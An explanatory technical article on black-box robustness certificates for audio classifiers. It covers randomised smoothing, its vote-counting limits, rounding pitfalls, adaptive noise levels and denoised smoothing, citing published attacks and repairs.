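# Black-box robustness certificates for deep classifiers, and their limits on audio

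## What a robustness certificate claims about an audio classifier

An audio classifier is a program that takes a recording and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the word someone spoke, the source of a sound, the identity of a speaker, or whether a voice is synthetic. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using constants, called weights, learned from examples. Such a network can score well on a test set and still change its answer when someone alters a recording so slightly that a listener would hardly notice. A robustness certificate is a proven statement that no alteration in a specified set will change the classifier's answer. The certificate is black-box if it can be computed from the classifier's answers, without its weights.

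### A recording as a list of numbers

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements taken at regular intervals. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second gives 16,000 numbers, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The clip is then a vector, or a point in 16,000-dimensional space. Classifiers generally require inputs of a fixed length, so in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) cut or zero-padded spoken commands to one second and environmental sounds to five seconds, or 80,000 numbers.

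Many networks work on log-mel features instead, a time-frequency table computed from the waveform. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The program slices the waveform into short frames, which often overlap. From every sample it subtracts about 0.97 times the previous sample, which weakens the dominant low frequencies, and it multiplies each frame by a bell-shaped window that fades it at both ends. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency. The program squares these strengths, adds them up within triangular bands spaced roughly to match how people perceive pitch, and takes the logarithm of each total.

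Park and colleagues use a 400-sample window, a new frame every 160 samples, and 64 bands, which turn the one-second clip into a table of about 100 by 64, or roughly 6,400 numbers. The squaring and the logarithm are non-linear, and the banding discards information, so a given distance between two tables does not correspond to a fixed distance between two waveforms.

### The size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, and on purpose, to make the classifier get it wrong. Ryou and colleagues give the case of a spoken "stop" that a network takes for "go". How slight the alteration is depends on the ruler. Let x be the clip and δ the list of changes to its n samples, so that the classifier receives x + δ. Three measures recur:

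- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)
- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- signal-to-noise ratio (SNR): 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), in decibels, where a higher value means a smaller change

Suppose the one-second clip has a root-mean-square level of 0.1 and a loudest sample of 0.5. Its L2 norm is 0.1 × √16,000, or about 12.65.

| Change to the clip | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | SNR | Largest change against loudest sample |
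|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss: every sample moves by 0.001 | 0.1265 | 0.001 | 40 dB | −54 dB |
| Click: one sample moves by 0.1265 | 0.1265 | 0.1265 | 40 dB | −12 dB |

The last column gives the measure that Ryou and colleagues use. It becomes more negative as the change gets quieter, whereas SNR rises.

The hiss and the click have the same L2 norm and the same SNR, but their L-infinity norms differ by a factor of √16,000, about 126. This is the largest factor possible for two changes with equal L2 norms in a clip of this length. A guarantee against every change with L2 norm up to R therefore also covers every change that moves no sample by more than R/126, and R/126 is the largest per-sample limit it can guarantee. For the five-second clip, the divisor is 283. SNR also depends on how loud the recording is, so doubling the clip's amplitude without changing δ raises the SNR by 6 dB.

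### A passed attack test and a certificate

The usual way to test robustness is to attack the model. A program searches for a change δ, within some size limit, that flips the answer, and the model passes if the program finds none. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes robustness in terms of bounds on the smallest change that flips the answer for a given input, whose size is unknown. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that size and formal verification gives a lower bound, but a failed attack gives neither.

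A certificate for the clip x with radius R is the statement

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R,

where f is the classifier. "Every" is what trials cannot deliver. The clips in which each sample moves up or down by exactly 0.001 already number 2 to the power 16,000, which has 4,817 digits. Nor do failures have to lie where a search would look. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark whose builders planted failures on purpose in places that standard gradient-guided attacks have trouble finding. A model like that could pass the attack test and still be wrong inside the tested set.

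A certificate covers only one recording. It guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, so a classifier that answers "yes" to everything earns an unlimited radius on every clip. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which its answer is certified not to change within a stated radius. The certificate also covers only a chosen set of changes (the threat model), and the distortion from playing a recording through a cheap loudspeaker may well fall outside it. Finally, the proof is reliable only if the software that produces it is. Of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, eight returned at least one wrong verdict or reported a failure without a valid example of it.

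### What a method can deliver without the weights

Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee for a modified version of the original model, or base classifier. This smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over the base classifier's answers on many noisy copies of the recording, and needs only the base classifier's outputs. A theorem converts the lead in that vote into a certified radius, and no change to the recording with an L2 size below that radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee does not cover the base classifier, so it does not apply to the product if a firm ships the original network. Because the vote can only be estimated by sampling, the procedure may also issue a false certificate, with a probability of at most α, the failure level, which Park and colleagues set at 0.001.

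Other methods leave the model as it is and weaken the claim. They draw changes at random from a stated distribution, count how often the answer flips, and derive an upper limit on the flip rate that holds with a stated confidence. The property at stake is probabilistic robustness, which in its simplest form fixes one recording and requires

Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for randomly drawn δ.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue for a property of this sort. They argue that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy worst-case robustness, and that failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable when there is no attacker. Their version is more demanding in one respect, because it considers pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the real-world distribution and limits the distance between the network's outputs relative to the distance between the inputs.

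The argument relies heavily on the assumption that nobody is attacking. Suppose a toy classifier's winning score drops by the same small amount for every unit of harmful change in any of the 16,000 samples. An attacker who moves each sample by 0.001 in the harmful direction causes 16,000 small drops that add up. Noise that moves each sample by 0.001 up or down at random has the same SNR, but its effects mostly cancel. Its typical net effect is the size of √16,000 such drops, about 126 times smaller than the attacker's. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows why a model can survive a very large number of random draws and still fail against the first competent attack.

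Other reported figures are plain estimates, such as accuracy on noisy test recordings, the success rate of an attack, or an observed flip rate. Someone who tests a classifier on 1,000 noisy copies of a clip and sees no flips may report a flip rate of zero, though a true rate of one in a thousand would give the same result 37% of the time. The same trials could instead support an upper limit on the true rate, which would be above zero and have a known chance of being wrong.

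### How black the box is

"Black box" covers several levels of access. At the strictest level, a method can submit a recording and see only the label, as a customer of a remote speech service might. A less strict level also provides scores, such as 0.92 for "stop" and 0.05 for "go", which show how close the decision was. A method that uses gradients, the rates at which each score changes with each input sample, is not black-box, because computing them normally requires the model's weights. Randomised smoothing and counting flips both need only labels.

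Where the user can supply input also matters. If a service accepts waveforms and computes its log-mel table internally, a method that adds noise to the table needs access to the middle of the pipeline, even though it never reads the model's weights.

Some methods described as model-agnostic also need more than query access in practice. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean recordings may label noisy copies of a clip inconsistently, and a vote without a clear winner yields no certificate. Park and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the waveforms during training. Their certification step then used 10,100 labels per clip and did not need the network's weights, but a customer of a remote service cannot do the training that came before it.

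### Verification with the weights in hand

White-box verification uses the network's weights to compute how far its outputs can move. It replaces each audio sample xᵢ with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε and pushes these intervals through the network one operation at a time. For example, if a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between 0 and 2. If the lowest possible output score of the right label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no change within these intervals can alter the predicted label. Plain intervals widen quickly because they don't track which quantities rise and fall together. Better verifiers therefore bound each quantity above and below by linear formulas in earlier quantities, and split hard cases into smaller ones. The result holds for the original network, with no voting and no sampling error. However, the verifier needs valid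 bounds for every operation, which for speech includes the squaring and the logarithm in the log-mel computation.

Ryou and colleagues built such bounds and verified small recurrent networks, which process a recording frame by frame while carrying a memory forward. On spoken digits, replacing their linear bounds for the log-mel stage with plain intervals cut the share of clips certified by the basic version of their method from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. On a set of 35 spoken commands, with a network that was 80% accurate, their best method certified 75% of the correctly classified clips at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. At −100 dB, no sample changes by more than a hundred-thousandth of the loudest one. Even for a recording at full volume, that is about a third of the smallest step that the common 16-bit format can store. The other 54% of clips may also be robust at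 this level, since the bounds may have been too loose to certify them.

Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, verified networks that receive two or twelve extracted features per time step instead of the waveform. Their figures need some caution. For one network on recordings of Japanese vowels, 68% of sequences were robust when one feature could vary throughout the recording by the smallest amount tested, and 75% when all twelve could. If the permitted variation per feature was the same, an exact analysis could not give a higher percentage for twelve features, because any sequence robust to changes in all twelve is also robust to changes in one.

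Verifiers for other kinds of input have since scaled to much larger networks. The 2026 competition included an image network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, more than nine times the length of the one-second clip. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. But only 18 of those problems involve the large network, and some of the 18 alter a single pixel. The image transformers have two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Even on convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, the winning tool exceeded the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe concerns speech. So the length of a recording no longer rules out white-box verification by itself, but there is little evidence that such verification would work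 on a full-sized audio model.

A probabilistic guarantee can be white-box too. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, begin with the margin g(x), the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival, so that the prediction beats that rival as long as g(x) is positive. A white-box verifier supplies a linear function A·x + d that lies below g everywhere in the permitted set. A worst-case analysis looks for the minimum of this function. PROVEN computes the probability that it stays positive when the input X is random:

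Pr[g(X) > 0] ≥ Pr[A·X + d > 0].

For Gaussian noise and for independent bounded noise, the right-hand side has a closed-form value or lower bound, so the method needs no trials. On image classifiers, Weng and colleagues could certify changes up to 78.9% larger for small networks and 32.8% larger for large ones by accepting a probability of 99.99% instead of certainty. That probability is over the draw of the noise, whereas the failure level α in randomised smoothing is the chance that an unlucky sample produced a false certificate. Computing A and d requires the network's weights, which a service that returns only labels does not reveal.

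## How randomised smoothing certifies a prediction

Several groups had proposed randomised smoothing as a defence, classifying noisy copies of an input and combining the answers, before Lecuyer and colleagues proved that such a vote has a guaranteed radius. They used inequalities from differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. Those inequalities limit how much a noisy procedure's output distribution can change when its input changes slightly, and the labels of the noisy copies form such a distribution. Li and colleagues then enlarged the radius with tools from information theory, but both radii were smaller than they could have been. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone. Park and colleagues apply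 this version to audio.

Let f be the base classifier and ε a noise vector whose coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(x + ε) = c] is largest.

Call the winning label A and its probability pA, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem states that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

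R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

It still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB, which is fortunate, because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network. The runner-up can have at most what A leaves over, 1 − pA. Putting that in for pB gives the one-sided form that most programs use:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), provided that pA > 1/2.

The shorter, one-sided formula gives a smaller radius, or none, when the votes are spread over many labels. If A has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 30%, the two-sided formula gives a radius of 0.20σ and the one-sided formula gives none. Neither formula includes the number of samples in the recording, although that number strongly affects how audible a perturbation of a given radius is.

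### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

Suppose we know only that f labels noisy copies of the recording x as A with probability pA. The proof calculates the most that this probability could fall if we shift x by δ.

Write X for a noisy copy of the original recording and Y for a noisy copy of the altered one. Both are Gaussian clouds of the same width, but the centre of Y lies δ away from the centre of X. At any point z, the ratio of their densities is

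density of Y / density of X = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

The only thing about z that matters here is δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies in the direction of the shift.

Suppose an adversary designs f. The region that f labels A must contain a share pA of the X cloud, and the adversary wants it to contain as little of the Y cloud as possible. The adversary does best by adding the points with the lowest density ratio first and stopping when the region holds exactly pA of the X cloud. Since the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ, the region is a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

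No other region with the same X-probability has a lower Y-probability. Let t be the density ratio at the boundary. Any other such region must replace some points of the half-space with outside points of equal total X-probability. The points removed have a ratio of at most t and the points added have a ratio above t, so the exchange can only add Y-probability. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions at a given false-alarm rate.

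The rest is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, and therefore

Pr[f(Y) = A] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

With pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the boundary is 0.0233 away. A shift of 0.01 leaves A with at least about 91% of the votes. The guaranteed share falls to one half at a shift of 0.0233, which is the one-sided radius.

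The two-sided formula applies the same reasoning in reverse to bound the runner-up's probability from above. In the worst case, the runner-up's region is a half-space lying in the direction of the shift, which gives it a probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ exceeds Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

The adversary's classifier also shows that the bound is tight. It has exactly the vote shares that the tester observed, and its smoothed version changes its answer as soon as the shift exceeds R. A larger radius could therefore be certified only by using more information about f than these shares. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional base classifier that gives the losing label on an interval centred on x and the winning label everywhere else. Any shift moves the cloud away from the interval, so the smoothed answer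 never changes, yet the radius that the theorem certifies can be made arbitrarily close to zero. By contrast, smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its answers, and R is the exact distance to its boundary.

### From counted votes to a certificate

In practice a tester has to estimate pA by running the base classifier. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

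1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of the recording, typically 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step must use fresh copies because reusing the first set would inflate the count for a label that was chosen partly by chance. If the first step picks the wrong label, that label will normally get too few votes in the second step, and the procedure will abstain rather than issue a false certificate.

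The lower bound comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The count k follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability pA. The bound is the value of p at which k or more successes would have probability exactly α. If the true pA were any smaller, a count this high would have had a probability below α. The method uses the exact binomial distribution, which avoids relying on an approximation that might fail when almost all votes agree.

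Take σ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, and suppose that 9,900 copies vote for the candidate. The raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 0.0233. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.9865, with a radius of 0.0221, so the allowance for sampling error costs about 5%. Other counts give the following:

| Votes for the candidate, out of 10,000 | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.0320 |
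| 9,999 | 0.9991 | 0.0311 |
| 9,990 | 0.9976 | 0.0282 |
| 9,900 | 0.9865 | 0.0221 |
| 9,000 | 0.8904 | 0.0123 |
| 6,000 | 0.5847 | 0.0021 |
| 5,100 | 0.4945 | none (abstain) |

The radius is very sensitive to votes for other classes when the vote is nearly unanimous. Compared with a unanimous vote of 10,000, one vote for another class lowers the radius by about 3%, and a hundred lower it by 31%. A candidate class needs roughly 5,155 of the 10,000 votes for a nonzero radius.

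The votes also have to be independent. The theorem allows f to be random, but Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that f's output must not depend on earlier queries. They give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and the other label after that. A more realistic example would be a remote speech service that adapts to the speaker during a session.

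Predicting the smoothed classifier's label takes far fewer copies than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the lead between the two highest counts, and abstain if it could. When 100 votes are split between two labels and α is 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 of them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the procedure abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

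An attacker can try to exploit abstention by looking for a change slightly smaller than R that leaves A with just over half of the votes, which would make the prediction program abstain most of the time. The certificate rules out a different answer from g, but it does not rule out an abstention by the program that estimates g, and for a device listening for "stop" an abstention may be as bad as an error. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. By the formula above, keeping A at 60% or more of the votes reduces the radius by 0.25σ, from 0.0221 to 0.0196 in the example.

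### The ceiling set by the number of copies

If all n copies vote for the same label, the Clopper–Pearson bound solves pⁿ = α, so it equals α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.20σ for 10,000 noisy copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. This limit applies even to a base classifier that gives the same answer to every input, whose true radius is infinite. A better confidence bound would not raise the limit. If a method gave a lower bound on pA above α^(1/n) after n unanimous votes, then for some value of pA below that bound, the votes would be unanimous with probability greater than α, and the method would fail more often than α allows.

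The number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius grows very quickly:

| Radius to certify | Unanimous votes needed (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |

A tester who needs only a modest radius can use fewer noisy copies for easy recordings, as long as the number is fixed beforehand or the bound accounts for repeated checks of the count. Adding many more copies extends the maximum certifiable radius only slightly, by 19% when going from 10,000 copies to 100,000.

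The ceiling explains why the median certified radii match across two audio data sets. At σ = 0.01, Park and colleagues report a median of 0.031986 (3.20σ) for both spoken keywords and environmental sounds, which is the ceiling for 10,000 copies. The medians at their other three noise levels, from 0.0025 to 0.02, are also 3.20σ on both data sets. At least half of the radii behind each median therefore came from unanimous votes, so the median reflects the number of copies and the chosen σ, and does not measure how much further those answers would hold. With ten times as many copies, the median might have risen by up to 19%, or not at all.

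Raising σ increases the largest certifiable radius in proportion, but noisier copies are harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The best classifier at each radius certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Accuracy fell much less in the experiments of Park and colleagues. The share of keyword clips with a correct answer and a radius above zero fell from 92.25% at σ = 0.0025 to 92.10% at σ = 0.02, and the share for environmental sounds fell from 68.70% to 65.53%. Noise at these levels evidently disturbs the keyword network very little, which is also why so many of the votes are unanimous.

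### Query costs and false certificates across a test set

Each clip needs 10,100 labels, with one query per label, so one pass over the 5,074 keyword test clips of Park and colleagues takes about 51 million queries at each noise level. That is an ordinary workload for a small network on a local graphics processor, but a remote service that answers a hundred queries a second would need about six days. Each new recording requires another 10,100 queries.

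The failure level also applies to each certificate separately. At α = 0.001, up to about five of 5,074 certificates can be expected to be false. If the failures were independent and each had the full probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. The real number of false certificates is probably lower, because an overestimate of pA makes a certificate false only if the smoothed classifier changes its answer inside the overstated radius, and few networks are as vulnerable as the half-space in the proof.

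Five clips in 5,074 amount to about a tenth of a percentage point of certified accuracy. The certified accuracy that a program reports is an estimate, since it counts the certificates that the program issued. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that makes the figure hold with high probability, but they leave it out of their main results because the difference was negligible for small α.

The failure probability α matters more when someone singles out one clip, such as the one with the largest radius, or claims that every certificate in the set is true. The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of clips. For 5,074 clips and 10,000 noisy copies of each, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.20σ to 2.96σ, and the guarantee then covers the whole set. The correction works even if the failures are related. Rerunning the procedure on a clip that failed to get a certificate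 requires the same correction, since ten attempts at α = 0.001 can produce a false certificate with a probability of almost 1%.

### Answers that are certified and wrong

The smoothed classifier and the base classifier can give different labels even to the clean recording x. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a Gaussian distribution has almost no mass near its centre, so none of the noisy copies closely resembles x, and f(x) could be wrong even if every vote is right. If the base classifier gives all the noisy copies the same wrong label, that label still gets a large radius.

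*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack that alters an image so that its noisy copies, as well as the image itself, receive a wrong label. The attack adjusts the image step by step to lower the loss for the wrong label, averaged over 400 noisy copies. It does not cap the L2 norm of the change, but it penalises changes that are rough, that shift the average colour or that affect the colour channels differently, so the result looks like the original with slightly different shading. The attack needs gradients, so it is not black-box.

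On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, attacked images received larger average radii for their wrong labels than natural images did (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5, and 0.22 against 0.14 at σ = 0.12). The ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's text suggests. At σ = 0.25 the two averages were nearly equal, and at σ = 0.5 the attacked images had a mean radius of 0.38, against 0.61 for natural images. The attack might have done better with more target labels, since Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet.

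All these certificates are true. Every image within the stated distance of the altered image gets the same wrong label, and the original image lies further away. But a large radius is not a sign that an input is genuine or its label correct. A rule that accepts only predictions with large radii would have let these CIFAR-10 attacks through more readily than ordinary pictures.

A certified radius can help an attacker who knows it, because they don't have to try any smaller change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to search for small harmful changes. The attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks did and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. A public service that returns a radius with every answer therefore gives attackers useful information, though this is not an objection to issuing certificates.

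### When rounding breaks the proof

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates by exploiting rounding errors in the computed radius. Their program finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, takes a step of exactly the certified length, and searches neighbouring floating-point numbers for one that changes the prediction. The attack succeeded against random linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, about 50% of the time when ordinary software measured the size of the change, and about 5% of the time when they required a guaranteed upper limit on that size.

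Jin and colleagues recommend calculating the radius with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each step, and reporting the lower limit. With this repair, their attack on random linear classifiers stopped working altogether. They reject subtracting a small safety margin from every radius because rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations, and they can construct linear classifiers for which a margin of 0.1 is not enough.

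Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, even though α was 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and doubt the method. In their reading, Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the wrong label won a simple majority of sampled votes, with no confidence bound at the altered image. The attack also tries candidates one after another, each with fresh randomness, so eventually one will appear to succeed by luck. These objections are serious, and they make the 21.11% figure poor evidence that smoothing fails at anything close to that rate.

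Voráček and Hein also found a deeper problem, which is that floating-point rounding can make a certificate false. Their example is a base classifier that receives a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the original number. In exact arithmetic the check always passes, but in floating-point arithmetic every operation rounds, and how often the check passes depends on which input the noise was added to. All noisy copies of 210/255 pass, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

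The proof fails for rounded noise because it needs the noise distributions around the two inputs to overlap. Exact Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere, but rounded ones consist of separate points, and the points that noise can reach from one starting value may be unreachable from another. The chance of overlap shrinks as the number of coordinates grows. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, Voráček and Hein find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in each value. The probability that a noisy copy of the first image could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most about two in ten million. The votes at one image then carry practically no information about the votes at the other, unless we assume that the base classifier ignores the last few digits of its inputs.

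They also build a classifier to which the usual procedure gives a radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, although each image has a counterexample within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could hide a similar classifier in a product, and standard network layers can implement the core of the trick. This is especially awkward for black-box certification, because its main attraction is that it assumes nothing about the base classifier, and an auditor who sees only labels cannot check for a hidden test of this kind.

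The repair samples rounded noisy values directly instead of adding noise to the input. The program fixes a grid of allowed values and treats rounding to that grid as part of the base classifier. After rounding, each noisy value can take only finitely many levels, whose probabilities the program computes in advance to as many digits as it needs. It then draws random integers and looks up the corresponding levels. In the example above, this method certifies the correct radius of 0.6. The repair makes almost no difference for ordinary image networks. At σ = 0.25, one network had a certified accuracy of 60.0% at radius 0.5 with the repair and 60.2% without it. There is therefore no sign that ordinary networks have been receiving false certificates to any significant extent, though Voráček and Hein note that failing to find counterexamples does not prove there are none.

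Drawing new noise in this way for every image takes 31.70 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. Drawing it once and reusing it for the whole test set cuts this to 9.87 seconds. Each certificate remains valid, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could make many certificates wrong at once.

Recordings in the common 16-bit format already lie on a grid, but resampling them or changing their gain moves them off it. Voráček and Hein suggest rounding such an input to the grid, certifying the rounded version, and subtracting the distance between the two from the certified radius. If the grid has the 16-bit spacing of 1/32,768, rounding can move a one-second clip of 16,000 samples by at most √16,000/65,536, or 0.0019. That is 6% of the largest possible radius at σ = 0.01 with 10,000 copies, and 24% at σ = 0.0025. A finer grid reduces the loss in proportion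 but requires computing more probabilities in advance.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

The standard theorem uses one σ for every input, but no single value suits all of them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that reaches 86.6% accuracy at σ = 0.25 but certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, because the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at that σ is 0.80. At σ = 1.0, it certifies 19.3% of the images at a radius of 1.0, but its accuracy falls to 48.0%.

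Trying several noise levels on each recording and keeping the one with the largest radius would make the certificate invalid. The proof compares noise distributions of the same width around the original and altered recordings, but an attacker might alter the recording in a way that makes the program choose a different σ. Súkeník and colleagues showed that the half-space argument permits σ to vary only slightly from one input to the next. Other researchers stored a region of constant σ around each test input as it arrived, which made later certificates depend on earlier inputs.

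Sun and colleagues prove that σ needs to be constant only within the certified radius. They use a different proof of the theorem, which shows that a shift of length ‖δ‖₂ can change Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. In their system, a small second network picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They smooth this selector with a fixed amount of noise and certify its choice up to some radius. They then smooth the main classifier with the chosen σ and certify its label as usual. If the selector's choice holds up to 0.4 and the label up to 0.6, the final radius is 0.4. The two failure probabilities add up, so each stage is allowed α/2. Certification took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

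At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the new system certified 45.3% of the images, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method with input-dependent noise and 57.0% for a fixed σ of 0.25. On ImageNet, a fixed σ did better than the new system at every radius listed, with σ = 0.5 ahead up to a radius of 1.5 and σ = 1.0 ahead at 2.0. When the radius that matters is known in advance, a single σ tuned to that radius is therefore the better choice. The adaptive system suits people who want one classifier with reasonable results at both small and large radii. It does not raise the sampling ceiling, and halving α lowers it slightly, from 3.20 to 3.17 times the chosen σ.

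The selector could in principle be trained for a classifier that returns only labels, because Sun and colleagues estimate each training example's radius at every candidate σ using only the classifier's votes on 100 noisy copies. For their best results they also retrained the main classifier, which requires access to its weights. All their experiments used images, with a denoising network in front of the classifier. For audio, the published noise levels may be too low for a selector to help much. In Park and colleagues' results, the median radius is at the ceiling at all four levels and rises with σ, so the largest σ of the four is best for a typical clip.

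## Cleaning the noisy recording before an unchanged classifier

A classifier trained only on clean inputs tends to give noisy copies of an input inconsistent labels or the same wrong label, so smoothing it unchanged usually certifies little. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed ordinary image classifiers without changing them. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 4%. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier was right about 10% of the time even without an attack, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

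### Training the classifier on noise

The oldest remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training examples, usually at the σ the tester will later use for certification. This requires access to the weights and the training data, and often a separate network for each noise level. Park and colleagues used one training noise level for all four certification levels, but all their noise was faint.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, also add an attack to the training. For each training image with the right label y, their program searches nearby for an image x′ that maximises

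−log( average over the noise ε of F(x′ + ε)_y ),

where F(·)_y is the base classifier's score for y. Averaging the scores before taking the logarithm makes this an attack on the vote itself. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the logarithms instead, which looks for an image that fools the base classifier despite the noise, and found it ineffective. The program estimates the gradient from one to eight noisy copies of x′ and then trains the network on those same copies.

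The certificate still comes only from counting votes, and adversarial training improves it because the new base classifier gets more of those votes right. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. A version of the attack that uses only labels was weak, probably because its gradient estimates were too noisy. Even with a stronger version, the training would need access to the classifier's weights.

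### A denoiser as part of the classifier

Someone who cannot retrain the classifier f can put a denoiser D in front of it. D receives a noisy copy and returns an estimate of the clean input, which f then labels. The smoothed classifier becomes

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(D(x + ε)) = c] is largest.

The theorem still holds because it applies to any function from inputs to labels, including the denoiser D followed by the classifier f. The proof compares the Gaussian distributions of noisy copies around x and x + δ, and D acts only after the noise is added. The region labelled A now consists of every noisy input that f labels A after denoising. The proof covers this region whatever its shape, because it already assumes the worst possible one. A bad denoiser lowers the vote share and therefore the radius, but it doesn't make the certificate false. D may also be random, as long as it draws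 fresh randomness for each noisy copy.

However, if a product cleans the recording before adding the noise, the radius applies to changes in the cleaned recording, and D could turn a small change in the original into a larger one. The certificate also applies to the majority vote of the pair, not to a single pass through D and f.

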